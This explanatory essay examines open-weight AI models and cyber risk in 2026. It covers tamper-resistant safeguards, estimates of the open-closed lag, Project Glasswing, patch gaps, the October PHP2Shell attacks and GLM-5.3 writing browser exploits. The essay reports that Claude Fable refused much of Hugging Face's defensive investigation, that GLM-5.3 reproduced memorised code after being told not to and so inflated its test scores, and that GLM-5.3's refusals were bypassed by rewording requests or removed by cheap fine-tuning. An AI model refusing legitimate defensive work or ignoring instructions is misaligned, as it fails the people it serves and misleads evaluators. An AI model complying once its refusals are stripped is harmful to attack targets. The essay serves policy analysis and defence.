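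Some researchers hope to give people part of the benefit of open weights while the developer keeps some control. In a split deployment, users run most of the model on their own machines, and the developer keeps a few layers on its servers. Developers could use this as a trial before a full open release. However, attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, at least in the small models that researchers have studied. Split deployment is also slow, because the two parts have to exchange data for every word the model produces.

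Another option is to encrypt the model so that it runs only with the developer's help. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which is tens of thousands of times more.

Tracing could reveal how often people tamper with models, although it doesn't prevent tampering. A developer can hide an identifying pattern in the weights, or a researcher can compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. But compression and further fine-tuning can make the hidden patterns undetectable, and mapping all the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons.

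### What is a temporary safeguard worth?

A safeguard can be useful without being permanent. Locks and safes also fail eventually, but they deter people who lack the skill or patience to open them. A model that takes months to alter gives defenders more time than one that takes minutes.

The number of training steps a safeguard withstands is a poor guide to how long it delays an attacker. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material may be the greater obstacle, but nobody knows how much it slows attackers down. An attacker working on a filtered model needs text that contains the missing knowledge, and may not recognise good material without already having that knowledge. The obstacle is much smaller for a model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it.

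As with ordinary refusals, one person can defeat a safeguard and share the result with everyone else. Suppose that *n* people manage to defeat a safeguard, and that each has a probability *p* of posting the altered model online. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them posts it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p*, the chance that a person who defeats the safeguard posts the altered model, is 10%. If 1,000 people defeat it, somebody will almost certainly post the model. If a better safeguard cuts that number fifty-fold, to 20, the probability is still 88%. Cutting it from 20 to 2 lowers the probability to 19%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why making tampering moderately harder may do little to keep altered models off the internet, since the safeguard has to stop nearly everyone who would be willing to share one.

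A moderate safeguard can still delay the first altered copy, though the delay will shrink as attack methods improve. It is also more effective against people who would keep an altered copy to themselves, as a criminal group might.

Weaker safeguards are most useful against accidents. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on medical notes isn't trying to remove its safeguards, so they only have to survive ordinary fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues found that a defence called CRL reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it did almost nothing against deliberate attacks. This would make an open model safer for the businesses that build on it, even if criminals could still alter it.

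### Do developers have a reason to use these methods?

Private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, according to Casper and colleagues. The main reason is probably that misuse mostly harms other people. Customers also compare models on ability, and tamper-resistant training can make a model noticeably worse. In the *TamperBench* results, a model trained with TAR failed most of an ordinary exam.

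Filtering takes less computing power, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But a developer has to decide what to remove before training begins, and may learn only at the end of a long and expensive run that the filter missed something. Fixing that could mean retraining the model from scratch, which gives a developer rushing to match its competitors a reason to avoid filtering.

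Legal liability could, however, encourage developers to build such safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers have a duty under ordinary negligence law to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and might be liable if criminals can easily adapt their models to do serious damage. This seems plausible, but a victim would need to show which model the attacker used, and misuse of a downloaded copy is hard to trace. A claim would also be stronger if effective precautions existed, but for now a developer can reasonably answer that no available method would have stopped a determined attacker.

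Researchers outside the companies also have reasons to avoid working on these safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe the work as risky for a researcher, with limited reward, because even a successful safeguard will work only up to a point. Some major developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against people who test their safeguards in good faith, and some use licence terms or technical barriers to obstruct such tests. This weakens the argument that openness leads to better safeguards, because that argument assumes outsiders are free to look for flaws and report them.

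Developers that want to release very capable models have the best reason to invest in safeguards that survive release. If a developer could show that a model lacked a dangerous ability and that nobody could cheaply add it, it could publish weights it would otherwise have to keep private. Good safeguards might also protect open models from public or political backlash after a serious incident. But these benefits depend on someone checking the developer's claims and treating unprotected releases differently.

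Even a conscientious developer may doubt that adding a safeguard is worthwhile if an equally capable model without one is already free to download. The safeguard would matter most in the first open model to reach a new level of ability, but that model's developer is also likely to be in the greatest hurry to release it.

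## How long do defenders have before open models match closed ones?

If an open model's safeguards fail, people can still protect the software, hospitals and other targets that someone might use it to attack. Defenders usually get some warning, because the most capable models so far have been closed and open ones have taken months to match them, a delay called the open-closed lag. Defenders with access to a closed model can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equally capable one. Whether the lag is long enough depends on how quickly the repairs reach the people who need them.

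### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. It combines each model's scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the best open model available that day. They counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the lags.

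Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. That was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5), so on these scores alone it was about five months behind. But Kimi K2.6's score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159, so it may not have been behind Gemini 3 Pro at all. Epoch allowed for this uncertainty by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the average lag from four months to six.

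*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. It found that GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk.

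CAISI, the US government body, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which is again a lag of about four months. In September it estimated about the same lag for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer estimate from October, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research.

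| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, 291 tasks | 5.7 |

### Could the real lag be longer or shorter?

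The lag may be longer than these figures suggest, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. If that applied to Epoch's May estimate, the lag would be closer to eight months. The private tests may understate what open models can do, though, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies, whose copies can perform worse than the original. The lag could also be longer because closed developers keep some of their best models to themselves, so a closed model may have had an ability for some time before anyone outside could measure it.

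Other problems make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, whereas an attacker could spend weeks fine-tuning one or improving the software around it. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus, and one of those attempts may succeed.

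An average can also obscure sudden jumps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. At their usual pace, open developers would have needed longer than usual to match it.

An open model can also match an older closed model while still trailing the newest. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another general index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. Defenders who use the newest closed model may therefore keep an advantage after an open model matches its predecessor, but this helps only if they can fix the vulnerabilities they find before attackers find them too.

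### Preparing during the lag

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she argued that a new ability is very expensive to develop at first but soon becomes cheap to reproduce. Stopping its spread would then require increasingly intrusive controls, so she proposed using the time before it spreads to prepare.

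*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, describes three kinds of measures that such preparation might include. Some make harmful use less likely, some stop it from doing harm, and others limit the damage afterwards. Against ransomware attacks on hospitals, for example, the police could arrest the gangs and hospitals could patch their systems. Offline backups, which matter most when no patch will arrive in time, would let hospitals keep treating patients after an attack.

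The buffer can be shorter than the lag, because it starts only when defenders can use the closed model or at least know what to prepare for. If a company builds a model that is very good at finding flaws and tells nobody for three months, a four-month lag leaves defenders with one month.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it tried to give defenders most of the lag before open models caught up. It kept the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, on the condition that they used it for defence. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the programme grew to roughly 200 vetted organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May, participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

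One of these flaws had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, including the whole period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Although anyone could read the code, the flaw went undetected until a closed model found it.

The 10,000 figure counts discoveries, not repairs. The number of machines that received a repair is even harder to know, because software makers often can't see who has installed an update. Firefox gives a better idea of what the programme achieved. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla had fixed 22 after an earlier search with Opus 4.6.

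Mozilla is optimistic about the long run. Attackers have had an advantage because they need only one flaw, but that advantage shrinks if a model can cheaply find every flaw a human expert could. Mozilla reports finding no type of vulnerability that people can find but Mythos Preview can't.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe Glasswing as a head start that ended when GLM-5.3 arrived in August. They work for Anthropic, which benefits if people regard its restricted release as a success and a competitor's open release as dangerous. The head start had lasted between four and five months by then, but it may not have been completely over. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months, if counted from GLM-5.3's release, would place that model slightly behind Mythos Preview.

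### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone finds it and reports it to the software's maintainers, developers write a patch, and users install it. AI has shortened some of these steps more than others.

Finding flaws has become much faster. The average vulnerability in the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied went unfixed for about four years, while Glasswing's members found 10,000 vulnerabilities in under two months.

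Reporting vulnerabilities can take longer than finding them, because someone has to check each result, remove duplicates and contact the right developer. Z.ai worked with Chinese security teams to look for flaws in open-source software. MyBigPlunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the company's count as 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, of which Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 when it announced GLM-5.3. Most of the others were still under embargo, which is normal while developers prepare patches, but it left a large number of known flaws waiting for repair.

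How long a patch takes to write depends on who writes it. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's paid staff had been working on the problem around the clock since February, and few projects could do the same.

Installing the patch is often the slowest step. Firefox can update itself, but many desktop programs contain their own copy of Chromium, the code behind Chrome, and depend on their makers to update it. *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, by the security company Hacktron, describes copies that were weeks or months out of date. On one computer, Slack was using version 132 while Claude's desktop program was using version 146. Chrome usually releases a major version about every four weeks, so Slack's copy was roughly a year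 older.

Attackers need much less time. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the open model, public information about two known Chrome flaws. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Peter Swire noted in 2001 that people can work out a flaw from its patch, but doing so used to require scarce experts.

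Anthropic tested how well AI could turn patches into exploits. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is private. Each Windows exploit gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The tasks differed, so the success rates of 44% and 38% are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that keeping source code secret may not slow a capable model down much. In Ross Anderson's terms, AI may be reducing λ, the factor by which flaws are harder to find without the source.

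Epoch then tried the attack with a model that anyone could download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but hadn't yet sent to users. Mozilla labels such fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details, so the model first had to identify the security fixes.

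*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a particular Firefox version, some simple tools and all the public information available on the version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet. It then worked alone, choosing which flaws to use and how to combine them. The goal was a web page that would read a private file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

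GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), took 12 to 48 hours to develop. A real attacker could have used a web page containing such an attack to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

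The attack needed more than the flaws revealed by published fixes. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that can't freely read the user's files, so the attack also had to escape the sandbox. GLM-5.3 did this with a flaw that nobody had published, and found it again in each of the six attempts. Faster updates would therefore have removed only part of the attack. After Epoch reported the flaw, Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, released on 27 October.

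This flaw also gives some reason to doubt Mozilla's optimism. Mozilla had searched Firefox with Mythos Preview and fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities in the spring, yet an open model found this serious one in the autumn. The flaw may have been introduced in newer code, or the earlier search may have missed it. Either way, the lag between closed and open models was too short to make even a well-funded browser safe.

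A similar attack on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000, which shows that defences can still make a large difference, although a better model might succeed. Mozilla has also changed how it publishes fixes. Thomas says in *Firefox* that Mozilla plans to stagger some of them, so that a fix for the part that displays web pages and a fix for the sandbox are less likely to be public at the same time. An attacker who works out the first flaw then has fewer clues to the second. Mozilla already keeps some tests private until users have the update, because a test for a flaw can reveal how to trigger it.

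### A browser and a hospital pump

The following timeline, with invented durations, shows why the same lag can be enough for one kind of software and far too short for another. Defenders get a new closed model on day 0, and attackers get an equally capable open model on day 120, about four months later. The timeline compares a browser, whose own developers run the closed model, with an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein and has a flaw in a library written by volunteers.

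| Stage | Browser: days taken | Browser: finished on day | Pump: days taken | Pump: finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reporting it | 1 | 21 | 30 | 50 |
| Writing and testing the patch | 20 | 41 | 100 | 150 |
| Installing it on most machines | 20 | 61 | 180 | 330 |

Most browser users have the patch 59 days before the open model arrives. The pump's manufacturer is still testing its patch on day 120, because a mistake could give a patient the wrong dose. The hospital then has to take each pump out of use to update it. Most pumps remain vulnerable for another 210 days.

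Even if open models lagged by seven months, the top of AISI's range, the pumps would stay unpatched for about four months after open models caught up. A better model for finding flaws would not help much, since finding the flaw takes only 20 of the 330 days. The hospital would gain more from a faster way to approve and install patches. It could also disconnect vulnerable pumps from its network, perhaps within a day, though nurses would then have to do some of the network's work by hand.

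The order of these steps creates a further danger. The volunteers might publish the corrected library on day 60, as soon as they finish it. The manufacturer needs that fix, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw. Once an open model can work backwards from the fix, attackers may need only a day or two to do this, months before the pumps receive the update.

Defenders also get the four months only for flaws that were already in the software when the closed model arrived. After day 120, attackers can use the open model on every new version and every new patch. Each time, Firefox's developers will have less than four months to get fixes to users before attackers exploit the flaws. On devices that nobody can update quickly, attackers will usually exploit a flaw before the fix is installed.

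### Does the lag depend on closed developers going first?

Open models lag partly because closed developers keep reaching new abilities first. There are two accounts of how open developers catch up, and they imply different things about what would happen if closed developers slowed down.

Developers of open models may copy closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They haven't proved it, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If copying explains most of open models' progress, a slowdown at the closed companies would slow open models as well, preserving the lag that gives defenders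 time to prepare.

Alternatively, open developers may be making most of their progress themselves. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. If most of the progress is their own, a slowdown at the closed companies would let open developers catch up, and the next dangerous ability might appear first in a model that anyone can download, leaving defenders no lag to use.

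Both accounts are probably true to some extent. The second could be correct even though it gives closed companies a convenient argument for continuing to race ahead. But going first helps defenders only if the company gives them access, and an open developer can also give defenders early access. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks. In the timeline above, finding the flaw alone would take longer than that.

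### Defenders without early access

Most organisations can benefit from Mythos Preview without having access to it. Mozilla could protect Firefox's approximately 200 million users by sending them patches. The Linux Foundation may have done the same for people who use widely shared open-source code by taking part in Glasswing.

The benefit is much smaller for a hospital or town council that relies on software from a minor supplier, or on programs its own staff wrote years ago. Glasswing's members had little reason to examine such software. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public relative of Mythos, in June, which gave smaller defenders about eleven weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. But when Hugging Face tried to use Fable to investigate the July attack, the model refused much of the work. Defenders who have to wait for an open model get no head start, because attackers get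 it on the same day.

jyn, in *A year to fix security*, says that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, did a lot of good, but finds it uncomfortable that the companies now sell them as products. The same essay argues that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3-Flash continuously. This is alarming in the hands of criminals, but it also gives small defenders a tool they could not previously afford, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

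However, a cheap model doesn't give a small team the time to check the model's findings and write the patches. Mozilla could assign engineers to 423 bugs in a month, but the unpaid volunteer who maintained XZ Utils had been struggling with an ordinary workload when Jia Tan offered to help.

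## What happened in 2026 when open models could write working exploits?

At the end of August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, an open model that could write working exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public since April because it feared misuse. The release of GLM-5.3 tested a long-disputed prediction that serious harm would follow once anyone could download such a model. In October, attackers targeted serious flaws in software that runs much of the internet. The limited evidence about which AI models were involved points mainly to closed ones, although the attacks at first looked like the predicted harm.

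### How good GLM-5.3 was

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. One of them, ExploitBench, required models to write exploits for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. In another test, models had to take control of what a program does next. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two other leading open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never did.

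Mythos Preview did better both times, but the margins were small enough to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good and every attempt were independent, a gap of at least six successes in 410 would appear more than half the time.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3. In a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

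CAISI, the US government body, had reached a similar conclusion on 17 September and, unlike Anthropic, does not compete with open developers. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far, about four months behind the best American models. Some of those were available only to vetted users, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Z.ai published figures too, which nobody had independently verified when Baptista and Chen reported them for Reuters in August. They compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but clearly worse at turning them into attacks, with 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. In a timed test it completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed model of April but was still well behind its successor. (Z.ai's ExploitBench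 score is much higher than Anthropic's 12%, probably because it gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit.)

Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. That training more than doubled the results on exploitation tests, and Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". This is worrying for open models in general because GLM-5.2's weights have been public since June, so another group with enough skill and computing power could presumably have trained them similarly.

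### What the tests may overstate

Writing an exploit is only part of an attack. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tried GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps, such as breaking into one machine and using it to reach others. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen an open model do better. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* also reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

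Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes the memorized code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found.

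This kind of memory helps more in a test than in a real attack. A model that remembers the original code can detect what the testers changed, but if a flaw has been in the code for twenty years, the remembered version contains it too. Scores on such tests may therefore exaggerate how well a model finds old flaws. Closed models also rely on remembered code, so the problem isn't unique to GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 did find previously unknown browser flaws in work with Anthropic's researchers.

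GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. This should concern defenders who want to run the model unsupervised on their systems.

### How well its refusals held

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request, but it cooperated in 64% of simulated cases after one simple change to the request and in 92% after another. A copy that Anthropic had modified to remove its refusals cooperated in every case. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026) cautions that these figures come from different conditions, so the 100% result doesn't mean that every attempt to get past the published model's safeguards succeeds.

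Removing the refusals took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400. The refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two standard sets of harmful requests, and the altered copy refused 12% of requests on another set. The altered copy did about as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few per cent on some hacking tests. Few people would have needed to spend the $4,400, because several developers posted altered versions within days of the launch.

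Anthropic reports that its own safeguarded Claude models didn't cooperate under the same conditions. Part of that difference has little to do with openness, because the 64% and 92% results came from the model as Z.ai published it, and better refusal training might have lowered them. Publishing the weights did make the altered copy possible, and no training method yet prevents that kind of alteration.

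According to Tom's Hardware, running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That would stop most amateurs from running it at home, but they may be able to use altered models online instead. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with Florian Brand, links to two companies that sell this kind of access, one of them to a version of DeepSeek.

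### A forecast on the eve of the attacks

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who often writes in favour of open models, argued on 6 October that the fears had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that was supposed to make Mythos Preview so dangerous, and its weights had been public for over a month, but he saw little evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought a leak would have led to more security incidents, but saw this as an acceleration of existing trends.

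Lambert's claim that an open Mythos would have been harmless in April is much harder to support than his claim about September. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months to find and repair serious flaws. Criminals who got an open Mythos in April could have exploited all of those flaws. If September was quiet, that may have been partly because Anthropic did not release Mythos openly in April.

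A month was also a short time to look for harm. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. When a PHP process runs out of memory, it jumps to its clean-up routine, which may then treat half-built data as complete. In the worst case, someone who exploits this can run commands on the server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years. They hadn't considered it urgent, and they had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions.

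According to Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026), three teams of researchers independently found the flaws in August and September with the help of AI. Events then moved quickly:

- **17 October.** Amazon recorded the first known attack attempt on one of its honeypots, decoy servers that exist to attract attackers.
- **20 October.** Details of the flaws leaked online.
- **21 October.** PHP's developers released patches, including some for old versions they no longer supported.
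- **24 October.** A honeypot recorded the first confirmed success, although its configuration made the attack easier than usual.
- **26 October.** The security company Dream reported break-ins at real organisations.

Amazon doesn't know how the first attacker learned of the flaws before the leak. Somebody may have passed on the researchers' findings, but if three teams could find the same flaws within two months, a hostile team could have found them too.

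Very few attempts succeeded. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. About one in ten organisations worldwide eventually saw an attempt.

Dream's report of 26 October describes the main confirmed damage. Attackers combined PHP2Shell with a separate Linux flaw to take complete control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, plus one internal management server. The firewalls, made by Palo Alto Networks, use PHP for their control pages, and two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. ITmedia's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that the attackers stole a service account's password, lists of users and private keys.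 Researchers tentatively linked the campaign to China. Palo Alto's researchers independently checked the attackers' tools and results, but withdrew a separate report of an attack on a European government body.

In early November the security company Kaspersky still knew of no large-scale compromise. The flaw is hard to exploit because the contents of a server's memory depend on the exact version of PHP, the extensions installed and the website's own code. An exploit that works on one server usually fails on another, so attackers have to adapt it for each target. Kaspersky reported that attackers had selected only 240 of the roughly 19,000 devices that turned up in the investigation.

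The actual damage is probably greater than what has been confirmed. Legal 500 warns that attackers who only read a server's memory may leave no trace. The flaw also caused harm without any break-in when European governments, Japanese banks and Dutch hospitals temporarily took services offline as a precaution.

### GitLab, Brotli and Plex

GitLab is a system that programmers use to store and work on code. On 21 October it patched a flaw with the highest possible severity score, and by the end of the month nobody had reported an attack that used it. Attackers did try to exploit a related flaw, which GitLab had patched on 12 October. Hacktron describes an attack on Alpine Linux, a volunteer project that makes a version of Linux. Alpine's staff had earlier tried to upgrade their GitLab server, but they installed version 19.3.4 by mistake, and the patch was in 19.3.5. Someone targeted the server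 on 20 and 21 October. Alpine then upgraded again, but the flaw remained because GitLab includes the fix only in its official packages and Alpine had built its own. Alpine found no evidence that the attacker had succeeded, but it rebuilt the server and reset every password.

Many programs include Google's compression tool Brotli in their own code. After Brotli's developers fixed a serious flaw on 21 October, Microsoft, Amazon and others had to update their products separately. The security firm ELLIO documented an attack attempt on 26 October. When it replayed the attempt 50 times in its laboratory, the last stage failed every time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) nevertheless listed the flaw as exploited the next day.

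Plex lets people stream their own films and music from a computer at home. The company fixed four flaws in early August. A researcher published a description of them on 16 October, and attacks began within about a day. The attackers installed software that used victims' machines to generate cryptocurrency or relay internet traffic.

| Software | Patch released | First known attack or attempt | Confirmed damage by early November |
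|---|---|---|---|
| PHP (PHP2Shell) | 21 October | 17 October | 25 systems taken over |
| GitLab, flaw of 12 October | 12 October | 20 October or earlier | None confirmed |
| GitLab, flaw of 21 October | 21 October | None reported | None reported |
| Brotli | 21 October | 26 October | Few public details |
| Plex | Early August | 17 October | Servers infected, number unknown |

### Which models were involved?

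Closed models seem to have played the larger part in PHP2Shell. Tom's Hardware credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with finding the flaws. Hacktron later tested how quickly AI could adapt the exploit to a new target, the step that limited the real attacks. Closed frontier models did it in hours, but the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. It sells security services, so it has some interest in making the threat sound serious, but that gives it no obvious reason to play down open models.

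Nobody has shown which model, if any, the attackers used. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but says it has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

Attackers reportedly used a closed model in at least one earlier campaign. ASPI's *Operation Endgame targets global malware networks*, a news digest from November 2025, cites a Wall Street Journal story that Chinese state hackers had used Anthropic's technology to automate break-ins at companies and foreign governments. In June 2026, Axios reported that security researchers feared GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible, but this was a concern about future attacks rather than a report that one had happened.

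This record probably overstates the role of closed models. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign because the hackers used its service, where it could see them. If they had run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, no company would have had records to examine. The security researcher Joshua Saxe expected this to attract criminals. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argued that private copies would let them manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in.

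The events of October don't settle whether open weights caused a wave of attacks. Closed models were enough to find PHP2Shell, so keeping GLM-5.3 private wouldn't have prevented its discovery. Hacktron's result suggests that open models would have added little to this attack, at least in its first weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about easier flaws. The attacks on Plex began so soon after a public description that the attackers may have needed little help from any model.

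Newer open models could perform differently. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Lambert and Brand discuss its surprisingly high score on a general index, where it ranked above GPT-6 Astra, and users' mixed reactions to it. A high general score is weak evidence of hacking ability. CAISI had found that the earlier Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, yet Kimi K3 scored zero on the Anthropic test where GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Finding out how dangerous K3.1 Pro is would require testing it on attacks.

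### Lambert's second thoughts

On 30 October, Lambert revisited his forecast in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He writes that he largely stands by it but is nervous, and that he isn't a cybersecurity expert. He now expects the whole industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for that. He says he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability.

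He still objects to the stronger warnings. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Lambert thinks such language gave the public and the US government the wrong idea. He notes that a flaw in a browser isn't an attack until somebody builds a malicious page and gets people to visit it. He also mentions a major incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, but doesn't consider that industry a good indicator because hackers have been robbing it for years.

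The evidence fits his revised position better than the original one. Twenty-five compromised systems, stolen passwords and a few days of closed websites were not a disaster for society. But "fine" is too mild a word for a month in which banks and hospitals switched off services because they couldn't patch fast enough. It is also hard to say who was right, because neither side had specified how much damage would count, or by when.

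### Are the old flaws being used up?

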